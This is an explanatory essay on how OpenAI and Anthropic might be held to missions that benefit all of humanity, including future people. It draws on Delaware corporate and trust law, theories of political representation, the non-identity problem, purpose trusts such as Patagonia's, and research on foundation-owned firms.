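# How institutions can represent everyone, including future people, in the oversight of AI developers

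## Companies that promise to benefit everyone

The founding documents of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), both state a purpose that covers all of humanity. Most of the people covered own no shares in either company, have no vote on its directors and cannot sue to enforce that purpose, and many have not been born yet. Older institutions have faced similar problems. State officials supervise charities on the public's behalf, courts appoint guardians for people who cannot act for themselves, and a few countries have created offices to speak for future generations. Whether institutions like these could hold an AI developer to its purpose depends mostly on what the law allows and how representatives are appointed, details that the companies' statements of purpose do not settle.

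### The wording of the two missions

A mission here means the purpose that a company or charity has written into its founding documents. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, shares this mission with OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before it first sold shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

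OpenAI commits to an outcome, while Anthropic commits to working in a way that aims at one. A strict reader could say OpenAI had not met its commitment if AGI left most people better off but some worse off. Anthropic's phrase "long-term" also includes people who will live later. OpenAI's wording has no time span, though "all of humanity" can easily be read to include them too.

Neither company has said how to measure success in its mission. Their mission statements don't specify how to weigh a cure for patients alive now against a small added risk of catastrophe in thirty years, or a gain for users in rich countries against lost jobs elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, a commentary on the company's restructuring, proposes that OpenAI define in its corporate charter what benefiting all of humanity means. Sarah Kreps, who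 directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that insiders are well placed to do this. She told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and still not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit.

OpenAI has also reworded its mission several times in the public tax forms that American charities file each year. Fortune (2026) lists the versions by year. In 2020 the aim was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. In 2021 it was to build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI added "safely" in the form for 2022, making the phrase "safely benefits humanity". Ebrahim (2026), a professor at Tufts University, documented the removal of "safely" from a later form.

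The edits did not alter OpenAI's legal purpose, which is set out in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates an American corporation. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which cleared the way for the latest restructuring, OpenAI agreed to keep the certificate's wording and to give the state 21 days' notice before the charity consents to any change in the business's mission. Still, for years the tax forms were one of the few places where an outsider could check how OpenAI described its aims, and OpenAI could change that description without anyone's permission.

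### A shareholder and a member of humanity

In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company wanted to be accountable only to humanity as a whole. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI staff, law professors and others who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quoted the remark in an open letter. The way companies answer to their shareholders gives some idea of how many formal procedures accountability to all of humanity would require.

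Delaware law governs both companies. A board of directors, usually a dozen people or fewer, runs the corporation. The directors appoint the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Shareholders do not manage the business, as the online legal textbook Open Casebook explains, but they elect the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provisions, they do this at an annual meeting, normally with one vote per share. If the company has set no date and thirteen months pass without a meeting, any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to order one. The Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions usually let holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director without giving a reason.

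A shareholder who states a proper purpose under oath may also inspect board minutes, the papers that directors received and three years of annual financial statements, if those records relate to that purpose. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, a court can order it to allow the inspection. Shareholders can sue directors who breach their duties, and they can sell their shares if they are dissatisfied.

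A nurse in Manila who has never bought anything from either company has no vote and cannot ask for the minutes. If an AI product injured her, she might have an ordinary legal claim, but it would be about her injury, not the company's mission. Anthropic explained her position in economic terms in the post that introduced its governance structure. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can bargain for terms that reflect what they give up. The general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge the company for harms or pay it for benefits. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities, and Anthropic expects those of AI to be larger than any before.

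Shareholders at OpenAI and Anthropic, however, have less say than the default rules would give them. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board, and a company that the co-founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Outside investors' votes therefore count for little at either company. Investors still have access to records and courts, and they can withhold the money that AI developers constantly need. Their advantage over the public lies more in these powers than in voting.

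### Fiduciaries, trusts, charities and public benefit corporations

The law has several ways to make one person act for another, and most rest on the idea of a fiduciary, which Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, defines as "a person to whom power is entrusted for another's benefit". Company directors are fiduciaries. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, they owe the corporation and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first, and a duty of care, which obliges them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will let a decision stand, wise or not, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. So even shareholders can rarely win a case by showing that directors judged badly.

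Trusts are older and simpler than modern companies. A founder hands property or powers to a trustee, who must use them for a beneficiary. If a father leaves money with his sister for his daughter's education, the sister is the trustee. She holds legal title to the money but may not spend it on herself, and if she does, the daughter can take her to court. The arrangement works because someone has both a reason and a right to complain. A founder can also set up a trust to pursue an aim instead of to benefit named people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one of these, so it has no named beneficiary who could take the trustees to court as the daughter could.

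A charity is an organisation whose purpose the law recognises as good for the public. It has no owners, and the people who run it may not divide its surplus among themselves. Its beneficiaries are often too many, or too vaguely defined, to watch over it, so in the United States each state's attorney general, its chief law officer, supervises charities on their behalf. The directors of OpenAI's charity owe duties to its "public beneficiaries", in the words of the agreement with the California Attorney General. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Although she represents humanity in this role, she is elected only by the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people.

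A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how PBCs differ from ordinary companies. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

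The public has no way to insist that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance its interests against those of shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders, unless its own rules require publication. Only shareholders with a large enough holding may sue over the balance. When Anthropic announced its trust, it conceded that PBC status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it. There is also little experience to go on, because the PBCs with publicly traded shares before Anthropic, among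 them the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were all far smaller.

### Why the public does not organise

Eight billion people usually will not act together to make up for their lack of legal rights, though in principle they could. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a campaign would benefit every member of a group, whether or not they helped, each member bears the full cost of his own effort but receives only his share of the result. A self-interested member will pay for the campaign alone only if his share of the gain exceeds its whole cost. That can happen in a small group, or in one where a single member has a very large stake, but it almost never happens in a large group of people with small stakes, where each person does better to wait for someone else to act.

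Suppose a safer but slower release of an AI model is worth one dollar to each of eight billion people, and a campaign to secure it would cost a million dollars. The campaign would return eight thousand times its cost, but no one would personally gain more than a dollar from it. Suppose also that the faster release is worth one billion dollars to the shareholders, and that one investor holds 5% of the shares. That investor stands to gain 50 million dollars and can hire lawyers immediately. The public may well lose, even though its total stake is eight times the shareholders'.

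Olson argued that large groups can get people to contribute through selective incentives, which reward only those who contribute or penalise only those who don't. A trade union, for example, can offer insurance only to its members. Governments instead compel people to contribute through taxes. People connected only by a company's mission to benefit them all can use neither method. They are diffuse beneficiaries, each with a little to gain or lose, and are too numerous and scattered to organise.

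Taken literally, the theory predicts more silence than there is. People do join environmental movements, and OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan, which would have ended the charity's control of the business, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Not For Private Gain had also campaigned against the plan. But the attorneys general had legal powers and paid staff, and many of the campaigners were former insiders or specialists. Most of the people whose interests were at stake probably never heard of the dispute, roughly as Olson would have expected.

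People who do not yet exist are harder to represent. A scattered public can still react when a harm grows large enough, as people have done by voting governments out and boycotting companies. Future people can do neither, however large their stake, and by the time they could complain about a decision, the people who made it may be dead. Nobody can ask them what they want, and the decision may even affect which people come to exist and what they value. Today's public cannot simply stand in for them, because the two groups may want opposite things. For example, a patient with a fatal illness has good reason to favour fast development of AI even at some risk to people born in 2080.

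### Accountability and the six questions

The word "accountable" in Altman's remark can mean little more than "well-meaning". Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability more strictly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A company's board and its shareholders fit this definition well. The directors report to the shareholders, the shareholders question them and vote, and a director can lose their seat or be taken to court.

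An AI developer that publishes a long safety report has only supplied an explanation. Gadinis is more hopeful about disclosure. He expects that the questions investors and others ask a listed company could discipline Anthropic as much as its special structure does. He may be right where greater safety also helps the share price, but this is less reassuring for a risk that falls mainly on people who hold no shares.

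Bovens's definition also assumes that a forum exists. Humanity has none, so someone has to represent it. A representative here is any person or body that acts for beneficiaries who did not choose it. Six questions help distinguish useful representatives from merely symbolic ones.

A representative's *mandate* defines whose interests it serves. Anthropic's trustees, for example, must ensure that the company balances shareholders' financial interests against the interests of everyone else, so they don't represent the public alone. *Selection* covers who picks the representative and who can remove it. A representative chosen by the company has a reason to be agreeable to it, and the beneficiaries cannot correct the choice.

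*Information* is what the company is required to show the representative. OpenAI has agreed to publish an annual report on its progress toward its mission. Shortly before the first report was due, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had never published how it interprets "safety and security", the words that limit what a committee of the charity's board may veto. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the veto reaches. *Power* is what the representative can stop. Some representatives can only advise, others can delay or forbid a decision, and others can only replace the people who made it, which is a slow remedy when a model is about to be released.

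Somebody must be able to act if the representative is lazy, captured or wrong. This is *enforcement*, and in the father's trust the daughter can do this. The last question, *durability*, is who can abolish the arrangement or remove its powers. Anthropic allowed large enough majorities of shareholders to change its trust without the trustees' consent, reasoning that an untested design might need repair. At OpenAI, the charity's board decides for itself whether to give up the special shares that let the charity control the business.

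## What it means to represent people who cannot choose their representative

Delaware's attorney general represents all of humanity in her dealings with OpenAI's charity, although most of humanity did not elect her and cannot vote her out. Political theorists disagree about whether a relationship like this counts as representation, because they treat different parts of the idea as essential.

### Authorisation, accountability and acting for others

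Most modern discussions start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Her simplest definition of representing people is making them present again where they are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the separate ideas she found within the concept. *Authorisation* is the process that gives a representative the position, such as an election or an appointment. *Accountability* is the power of those represented to punish a representative who ignores them, usually at the next election. A representative can meet both conditions and still do the job badly, since neither sets a standard for the work itself. That standard comes from *acting for* people, which means advancing their interests and responding to what they want.

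The eight billion people alive today could in principle elect a trustee for an AI company and remove one who served them badly. But no one has set up a way to hold such an election, and Olson's account of large groups explains why no one is likely to pay for it, so in practice people can neither authorise a representative nor punish one. Acting in their interests is easier, because a representative can run surveys, hold hearings and read complaints, and people can tell it when they think it has misjudged those interests.

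People not yet born cannot authorise a representative or punish one. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2010) points out in *Representing Future Generations* that their representatives will be gone by the time some of them exist. A representative can still try to advance their interests, but has to guess what those are. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, concludes that speaking for the unborn is not a form of democratic participation, because people take part through a representative only if they can authorise one. He regards it as an arrangement that might improve the moral quality of decisions. This is a more modest justification than elections have, but it does provide a test. Because future people can never consent to the arrangement, it has to be justified by producing better decisions.

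A weaker kind of accountability is still possible. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes punishing representatives from making them explain what they did and why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that punishment often fails even in ordinary politics, and that it can be more efficient to choose people who already want what the public wants and then expect explanations from them. The explanations can go one way, like the published opinions of the US Supreme Court, or the two sides can question each other. The living public could have a two-way exchange with someone who oversees an AI developer. Future people could have only a one-way account, which living readers would have to judge on their behalf. Choosing the right representative therefore matters more here than in a parliament, where voters can correct a mistake.

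The word "humanity" is also difficult because it can mean a collection of people or something more abstract. Pitkin saw the consequences of the abstract meaning in the work of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer. She wrote that, for Burke, interest has an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality", and she called one strand of his thought elitist. If humanity's interest exists apart from what any human being wants, a wise enough trustee can work it out without asking anyone.

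### The argument that everyone affected should have a say

The all-affected principle would give the public more than a wise trustee. Under this principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argued for it in steps:

1. A democracy needs an electorate before it can vote on anything. It cannot choose that electorate by a vote, because someone would first have to decide who could take part. Some other principle has to settle who belongs.
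2. Countries usually draw the line around a territory or a nation. This made sense because neighbours' actions affect one another.
3. What mattered, then, was the effect on people's interests, and living nearby was only a rough sign of it. A government's fishing quota binds only its own fishing crews, but it affects foreign crews too.
4. So everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
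5. Nobody can know whom a decision will actually affect until the group has decided. The electorate must therefore include everyone whom any of the possible outcomes could affect.

Lagerspetz illustrates the last step with a choice between a project and doing nothing. Suppose one option would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only the person actually affected had a say, whether that was A or B would depend on which option was chosen, so both need a say beforehand. Similarly, some translators may lose their jobs if an AI model is released, while some patients may go without a drug if it is delayed. A company that wanted to consult only the people affected by its decision would have to decide before it knew whom to consult.

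This step also makes the electorate enormous. Any dollar or hour spent on one purpose could have helped someone far away instead, so almost any decision could affect almost anyone. Goodin accepted this consequence, writing that in principle democracies ought to allow "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He conceded that this was impractical and looked for approximations, such as international law that would compensate people for decisions they had no part in.

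Critics treat the same conclusion as a refutation of the all-affected principle. Lagerspetz argues that people liked the principle because it promised to show where one electorate should end and another begin, but on Goodin's reading it draws no boundaries at all. It also gives little guidance when asking everybody is impossible. If the largest group a company could consult, perhaps its users, left out the people with most to lose, a small group might be a better choice. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö similarly argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that including only some of the people affected may tilt the decision in their favour, so it might be better to include none.

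The objection that too many people have an interest is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic than for a town council, because the two companies' missions already name all of humanity. For them the harder question is how much say each person should get. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that a person's vote should weigh more the more the decision affects their interests. A patient whose survival depended on a release would then outvote many people with a slight interest in it.

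The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proposed giving each future person a "guardian angel" who votes in that person's interest. Bowman's main finding in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022) is that some versions of the principle about who may vote then lead to total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. Adopting one of those versions would therefore settle a very old dispute in ethics before anyone voted.

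In a later chapter, which Fung and Gray (2024) included in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, Goodin limits the principle to identifying who should vote on matters that people ought to settle by voting. Other principles have to determine which matters those are, and one of them protects a private realm from public decisions. An AI company could fairly argue that its office lease belongs in that realm, but the same argument about its release dates seems weak when a release could put outsiders' lives at risk.

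### People who would not otherwise exist

Tännsjö sees that future people pose a problem for the principle that everyone affected by a decision must take part in it. If our decisions affect people who cannot take part, the principle is impossible to satisfy. He responds by denying that major political decisions affect distant future people, at least in the ordinary sense of "affect". He relies on the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out in the 1980s.

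The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's example of a community choosing whether to use up its natural resources or conserve them. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The choice also affects who is born, because under different policies people marry different partners and conceive children at different times, and a different sperm and egg make a different person. Parfit thought that after three centuries, nobody living in the community would have been born under both policies. Real policies also affect who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies. Most of them would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part.

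Suppose people today use up the world's resources, and a woman born three hundred years from now could complain to them. Her town is poor and short of fuel, but her life is worth living. They could reply that she would never have existed if they had conserved the resources, so they have not made her worse off. They could say the same to everyone else alive in her time. If a choice is wrong only when it is worse for someone, using up the resources seems to wrong none of these people, which many philosophers find impossible to accept. A powerful AI model could change where millions of people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. A developer whose decisions made life worse in 2300 could therefore give the same reply.

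Some philosophers accept that depletion is not wrong. Others give up the idea that a wrong needs a victim and compare the total wellbeing in each possible future, whoever enjoys it. This explains why depletion is bad, but it also implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish, because it could contain more total wellbeing. Parfit called this conclusion repugnant.

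A representative can avoid part of this debate by defending minimum conditions for whoever turns out to live. In the ordinary sense, harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a threshold notion, on which you harm someone if you cause her to exist below a minimum that people owe to everyone. This notion compares her life with that minimum, so it applies even if she would not otherwise have existed. The representative also does not need to know who she is. Whoever lives in 2300 will need food, and Thompson thinks it safe to assume that they will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease.

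Parfit doubted that a choice could violate the rights of people who were glad someone had made it. Defenders of the threshold answer that a person can be glad to exist and still have a legitimate complaint. They have more trouble explaining harms that leave people above the minimum. If falling below the minimum were the only kind of harm, a thief who took a rich man's new convertible would not harm him, because he would remain comfortable. An AI policy that left people in 2300 half as well off as they might have been could count as harmless for the same reason.

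The threshold also gives a representative of the unborn no grounds to object to human extinction, because if nobody lives after 2100, nobody lives below the minimum. To oppose a risk of extinction, the representative would have to speak for the living people who would die, or argue that a future with people in it is better than an empty one.

### Protecting later people's ability to decide

Thompson argues that if we cannot know what future people will want, their representatives should protect their ability to decide for themselves, which is a narrower job than looking after their welfare. People often use the same uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring future people. Thompson calls democracy's bias towards the living *presentism*. Voters prefer benefits that come soon, politicians want results before their terms end, and the people who will bear the later consequences have no vote.

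Thompson therefore proposes *democratic trusteeship*, in which living people act as trustees of the democratic process. In his modest version, they must leave later citizens at least as much capacity for collective decisions as citizens have now. In a more demanding version, which he admits may be unrealistic, they must increase that capacity as far as they can without reducing their own. Neither version requires trustees to know who will live or what those people will like. Later citizens may prefer referendums to parliaments, for example, and the trustees' task is to make sure they can still make that change.

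Thompson's idea of a trustee for the democratic process avoids most of the non-identity problem, because the trustee can ask whether working courts and elections will exist without asking who will use them. Thompson wrote about governments, but his idea also fits some decisions about AI. The trustee should oppose an AI system that would let a small group seize a state and keep it, or one that later governments could not switch off. It should also oppose extinction, which would end collective decisions. But many of a developer's choices leave later people about as free to decide as before. The choice between using computing power for cancer research or for advertising tools is probably one of these, and the trustee would have little to contribute to it. The idea is also of limited help where protecting people later would mean more deaths now, because it includes no rule for weighing one against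 the other.

### A delayed release, with invented figures

Suppose that a company can release a new model now or delay it for more safety work. The figures in this example are invented. The delay causes 200,000 deaths, because patients wait longer for medicines that the model would help find. It also lowers the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. A representative whose mandate is to serve "humanity" must approve or block the release.

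If the representative counts only the 8 billion people alive now, the delay saves 8 billion divided by 100,000, or 80,000 expected lives. That is 120,000 fewer than the 200,000 lost because of the delay, so release is better. If the representative also counts 80 billion people who will live later if the catastrophe does not happen, the delay saves 880,000 expected lives, which is 680,000 more than are lost, so delay is better. The break-even point is 12 billion future people.

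A discount rate, which gives a benefit less weight for each year people have to wait for it, can reverse the answer again. At 3% a year, a life 200 years from now counts for about 1/369 of a life today, because 1.03^200 is about 369. If all 80 billion future people lived 200 years from now, they would count as much as about 217 million people alive today.

| People the representative counts | Expected lives the delay saves | Lives the delay costs | Better choice |
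|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion living people | 80,000 | 200,000 | Release |
| The living and 80 billion future people, equally | 880,000 | 200,000 | Delay |
| The same people, with lives 200 years away discounted at 3% a year | About 82,000 | 200,000 | Release |

A small difference in the rate can change which option is better. At 1% a year, release is better by about 11,000 lives, but at 0.9%, delay is better by about 13,000.

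It makes sense to discount money because a dollar invested at 3% a year would grow to about 369 dollars in 200 years, but lives do not earn interest. Some people discount lives because the future is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit, notes that certainty does not fall at a constant rate. For example, a prediction that people will have exhausted some resource is more likely to be true of a later date than an earlier one. Others argue that later generations will be richer and can look after themselves. Thompson replies that knowledge and technology may not compensate them for irreversible damage. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth.

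The representative also has to decide whether to count the 80 billion at all. Tännsjö doubts that failing to bring people into existence affects them. Someone who shared that doubt and counted only effects on people would leave out the 80 billion at any discount rate, while a total utilitarian would include them. The estimate of risk can matter as much as the ethics. If the delay cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 30,000, a reduction too small for anyone to measure precisely, it would save about 267,000 expected lives among people alive today, and both could support it on that basis alone.

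Two honest representatives could therefore reach opposite decisions, and each could truthfully claim to have served humanity. A mandate only to serve "humanity" leaves the decision to whoever holds the post. Anthropic's phrase "long-term" is a reason to count later people, but it doesn't settle how much. A better mandate would state whether and how heavily to weigh people not yet born, and name someone other than the company to estimate the risk. Instead of adding up expected benefits and harms, it could also set a rule, such as a limit on the chance of extinction that no expected benefit could override.

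### Whether surrogates only voice their own views

Speaking for future people leaves so much to judgement that a sceptic may suspect representatives of repeating their own opinions with more authority. For example, a doctor may feel sure that later generations would thank us for early cures, while a safety researcher may feel equally sure that they would want caution, and no one from those generations can correct either of them.

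The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested reserving seats in parliaments for representatives of future people, elected by members of groups committed to environmental sustainability. Thompson cites the objection that the goals of such groups leave out some of the most important interests of future generations. The members would probably elect people who shared their existing cause, leaving future people's other interests unrepresented.

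Thompson accepts that trustees might use their power for their own ends, but he thinks they are more likely to have too little power to achieve much. He puts some hope in the role itself, because taking on a role can change how people think and act. Experimenters have looked for this effect by asking people to speak for future generations. The comparison with a child's court-appointed guardian is less reassuring, because the child can grow up and complain about the guardian, whereas many future people will be born too late to complain to the trustees.

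A narrow mandate leaves a representative less room for personal opinion. Suppose their only job is to protect future people's power to reverse a decision. A general dislike of chatbots would not be enough to justify objecting to a release. They would have to show that the release would weaken that power, and outsiders could check the claim.

It also helps if representatives give their reasons publicly. Thompson proposes *posterity impact statements*, modelled on the environmental assessments that the United States and European Union countries require. A government would have to justify any harm to future citizens' democratic capacities and show that no less restrictive course was available at reasonable cost. It would then defend the statement before an independent body. The representative in the invented example could publish a similar statement, giving the number of people it counted, its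 discount rate and its estimate of the risk. It might also have to explain why the company could not give the model to medical researchers first and delay the general release.

Such statements make bias easier to spot, but a clever advocate can usually find respectable reasons for a conclusion they had already reached. Their readers will also be people alive today, who share the same preference for early benefits. Narrow mandates have a drawback too, because a trustee who protects only later people's ability to decide does not speak for the 200,000 patients, so someone else has to. A representative who publishes a bad argument faces few consequences unless somebody has the power to reject it. Thompson would let his trustees temporarily halt a government's action, but independent judges would review the challenge, and the trustees could not overrule the government on their own.

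## Trusts set up for a purpose instead of for persons

Lawyers call a trust like Anthropic's, which pursues an aim, a purpose trust. English judges long refused to uphold purpose trusts unless the aim was charitable, because nobody could sue the trustees for ignoring it. Delaware and several other places have since changed the law to let a founder name someone who can sue, and some founders now use purpose trusts to control companies.

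### Why judges refused to uphold them

Ann Cracherode left the remainder of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he chose. Her next of kin, William Morice, asked the English Court of Chancery to declare the gift invalid, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Morice v. The Bishop of Durham*. The court did so in 1804. The judge, Sir William Grant, reasoned that a trust needs somebody in whose favour a court can order the trustee to act. Lawyers now call this requirement the beneficiary principle. Lord Eldon upheld the decision in 1805, adding that judges cannot correct a bad trustee or direct a willing one if they cannot tell what the trust is for.

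Cracherode's gift would probably have survived if she had limited it to charity. The attorney general could then have sued to enforce it, and judges have centuries of cases to help them decide which purposes are charitable. Benevolence and liberality cover much more than charity does. Lending a carriage to a rich friend, for example, would be liberal but not charitable.

The trust in the English case *Re Astor* (1952) looked more like those at today's AI companies. Lord Astor had put nearly all the shares of the company that owned *The Observer*, a British newspaper, into a trust. Its aims included good understanding between nations and the independence and integrity of newspapers. The judge held the trust void, both because nobody could enforce it and because its aims were too vague for a court to carry out.

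In *Re Denley* (1969), another English judge relaxed the rule. The trustees held land as a sports ground, mainly for a company's employees. He upheld the trust because the employees benefited directly and could go to court themselves, so in his view the old objection applied only to abstract or impersonal aims. But he excluded trusts whose benefit was too indirect or intangible to give anyone standing, the legal right to bring a particular case. If an AI developer became less careful, a nurse in Manila could hardly show a judge what she had lost the way an employee locked out of the sports ground could.

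### Laws that let the founder name an enforcer

Charity law is often a poor fit for someone who wants to tie a company to a mission. All of a charity's purposes must be charitable, so a trust that also has to look after investors' returns would not qualify. American tax law is another obstacle. Eldar and Ørberg explain in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that a private foundation, usually a charity with one or a few main donors, can owe a tax of up to 200% if it holds more than 20% of a business and does not sell the excess in time.

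Founders can avoid both problems under section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code. A non-charitable trust with no identifiable beneficiary is valid there if its declared purpose is "not impossible of attainment". The founder can name a person to enforce the trust, and the Court of Chancery appoints someone if nobody is willing and able to serve. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, calls this person an *enforcer* and makes enforcers fiduciaries unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. The changes apply to trusts regardless of when they were created.

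Many American states base their trust law on the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that each state can adapt. Section 409 of the code also allows non-charitable purpose trusts, but only for 21 years. Oregon extended the limit to 90 years (FindLaw, 2023). The Oregon State Bar (2025) explains that other restrictions in the section were still a problem for businesses. *House Bill 2598* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2019) therefore created the *stewardship trust*, a purpose trust designed to own a business. A committee of at least three people directs the trustee and, by default, votes the trust's shares in the business.

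Since 1997, the Cayman Islands, a British territory with a large trust industry, has had its own version of the purpose trust, called the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime), or STAR. A STAR trust can have beneficiaries as well as purposes, but the beneficiaries cannot enforce it.

| Law | Who can enforce the trust | What other people can do | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, section 3556 | An enforcer whom the founder or the court appoints; the trust's terms can give one person the exclusive right to sue | Ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, if they have more than a general public interest in the purpose and the terms allow it | Forever |
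| Uniform Trust Code, section 409 | A person whom the founder or the court appoints | The section gives them no role | 21 years in the model, 90 in Oregon |
| Cayman STAR | Only an enforcer | Beneficiaries cannot sue | Forever |
| Oregon stewardship trust | One or more enforcers, who have the rights of a beneficiary | The committee can remove an enforcer, unless the terms forbid it | Forever, if the terms provide for it |

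None of these laws lets an ordinary member of the public enforce a purpose trust. Delaware's exclusion of people with only a "general public interest" matters most here, because most people have no other interest in a trust for the benefit of humanity. They cannot ask the court to replace an enforcer who does nothing.

The founder's choice of enforcer therefore matters a lot. Oregon forbids an enforcer to serve as trustee or sit on the committee, and the committee must send the enforcers a financial report every year. But by default the committee can dismiss an enforcer without giving a reason, and the court must name a new one only if no enforcer is left.

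Delaware changed its trust law again in July 2026. A trust's beneficiaries can now fill a vacant post, including an enforcer's, if the trust's terms provide no workable way to do it, according to the *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) from the law firm Morris Nichols. A purpose trust without beneficiaries has nobody to use this power, so it still depends on the court to fill the post.

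### How Patagonia's trust controls the company

Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing, belonged to the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, until September 2022. He wanted to protect its values and give more money to environmental causes. In an open letter, he explained that a buyer might not have kept those values or the staff, and that selling shares to the public would have created too much pressure for quick profits.

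Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022) describes how the family that owned the company transferred all of its voting shares, which make up 2% of the stock, to the new Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which is non-voting, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental work.

The people who run the trust use its votes to elect the company's directors, who oversee the managers. Fortune (2022) reported that the trust must also approve changes to the company's legal charter, so the managers cannot rewrite the company's purpose on their own. Holdfast receives the profits the company does not reinvest, which Patagonia expected to be about $100 million a year, but it has no vote. Eldar and Ørberg explain that the family divided the shares this way for tax reasons. Because Holdfast does not manage the company, its income from the shares counts as passive and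 is exempt from income tax. The division also leaves the people in control with little to gain from putting profit ahead of the purpose.

In a full version of this design, an enforcer watches how the trustees vote and can ask a court to step in if they ignore the purpose. Patagonia did not name an enforcer when it announced the trust. The Chouinards guide the trust and sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. A critical article in Fortune (2022) pointed out that the family had given away the profits but kept control.

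That may work well while the family cares about the environment. Patagonia described the trust's job as preventing any departure from "the intent of the founder", and his relatives probably know his intent better than a stranger would. The arrangement offers less protection if their successors lose interest.

### What research on foundation-owned companies has found

Few large companies belong to purpose trusts, so the best statistical evidence comes from industrial foundations, which are similar. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business and has no owners itself. The brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk both have one. Industrial foundations are most common in Denmark, where a government agency supervises them, so they don't rely on a private enforcer.

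*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) studied 394 foundation-owned Danish firms between 2003 and 2012. It estimated that these firms had a 30% chance of surviving for more than 40 years, compared with 10% for other firms. Part of the gap exists because founders often set up a foundation when the company is already about 30 years old, so companies that fail young never join the group. But even among firms that had reached the age of 30, only 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone by the age of 60, compared with 80% of the others.

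Foundation-owned firms also relied less on debt and lost managers less often, after adjusting for the size of their management teams. They scored only slightly higher on a broader index of long-term behaviour (0.48 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1), and large foundation-owned firms scored below other large firms on investment. Thomsen and colleagues found no clear difference between foundation-owned and family-owned firms in how often they closed or merged, so any committed owner may provide much of the same stability.

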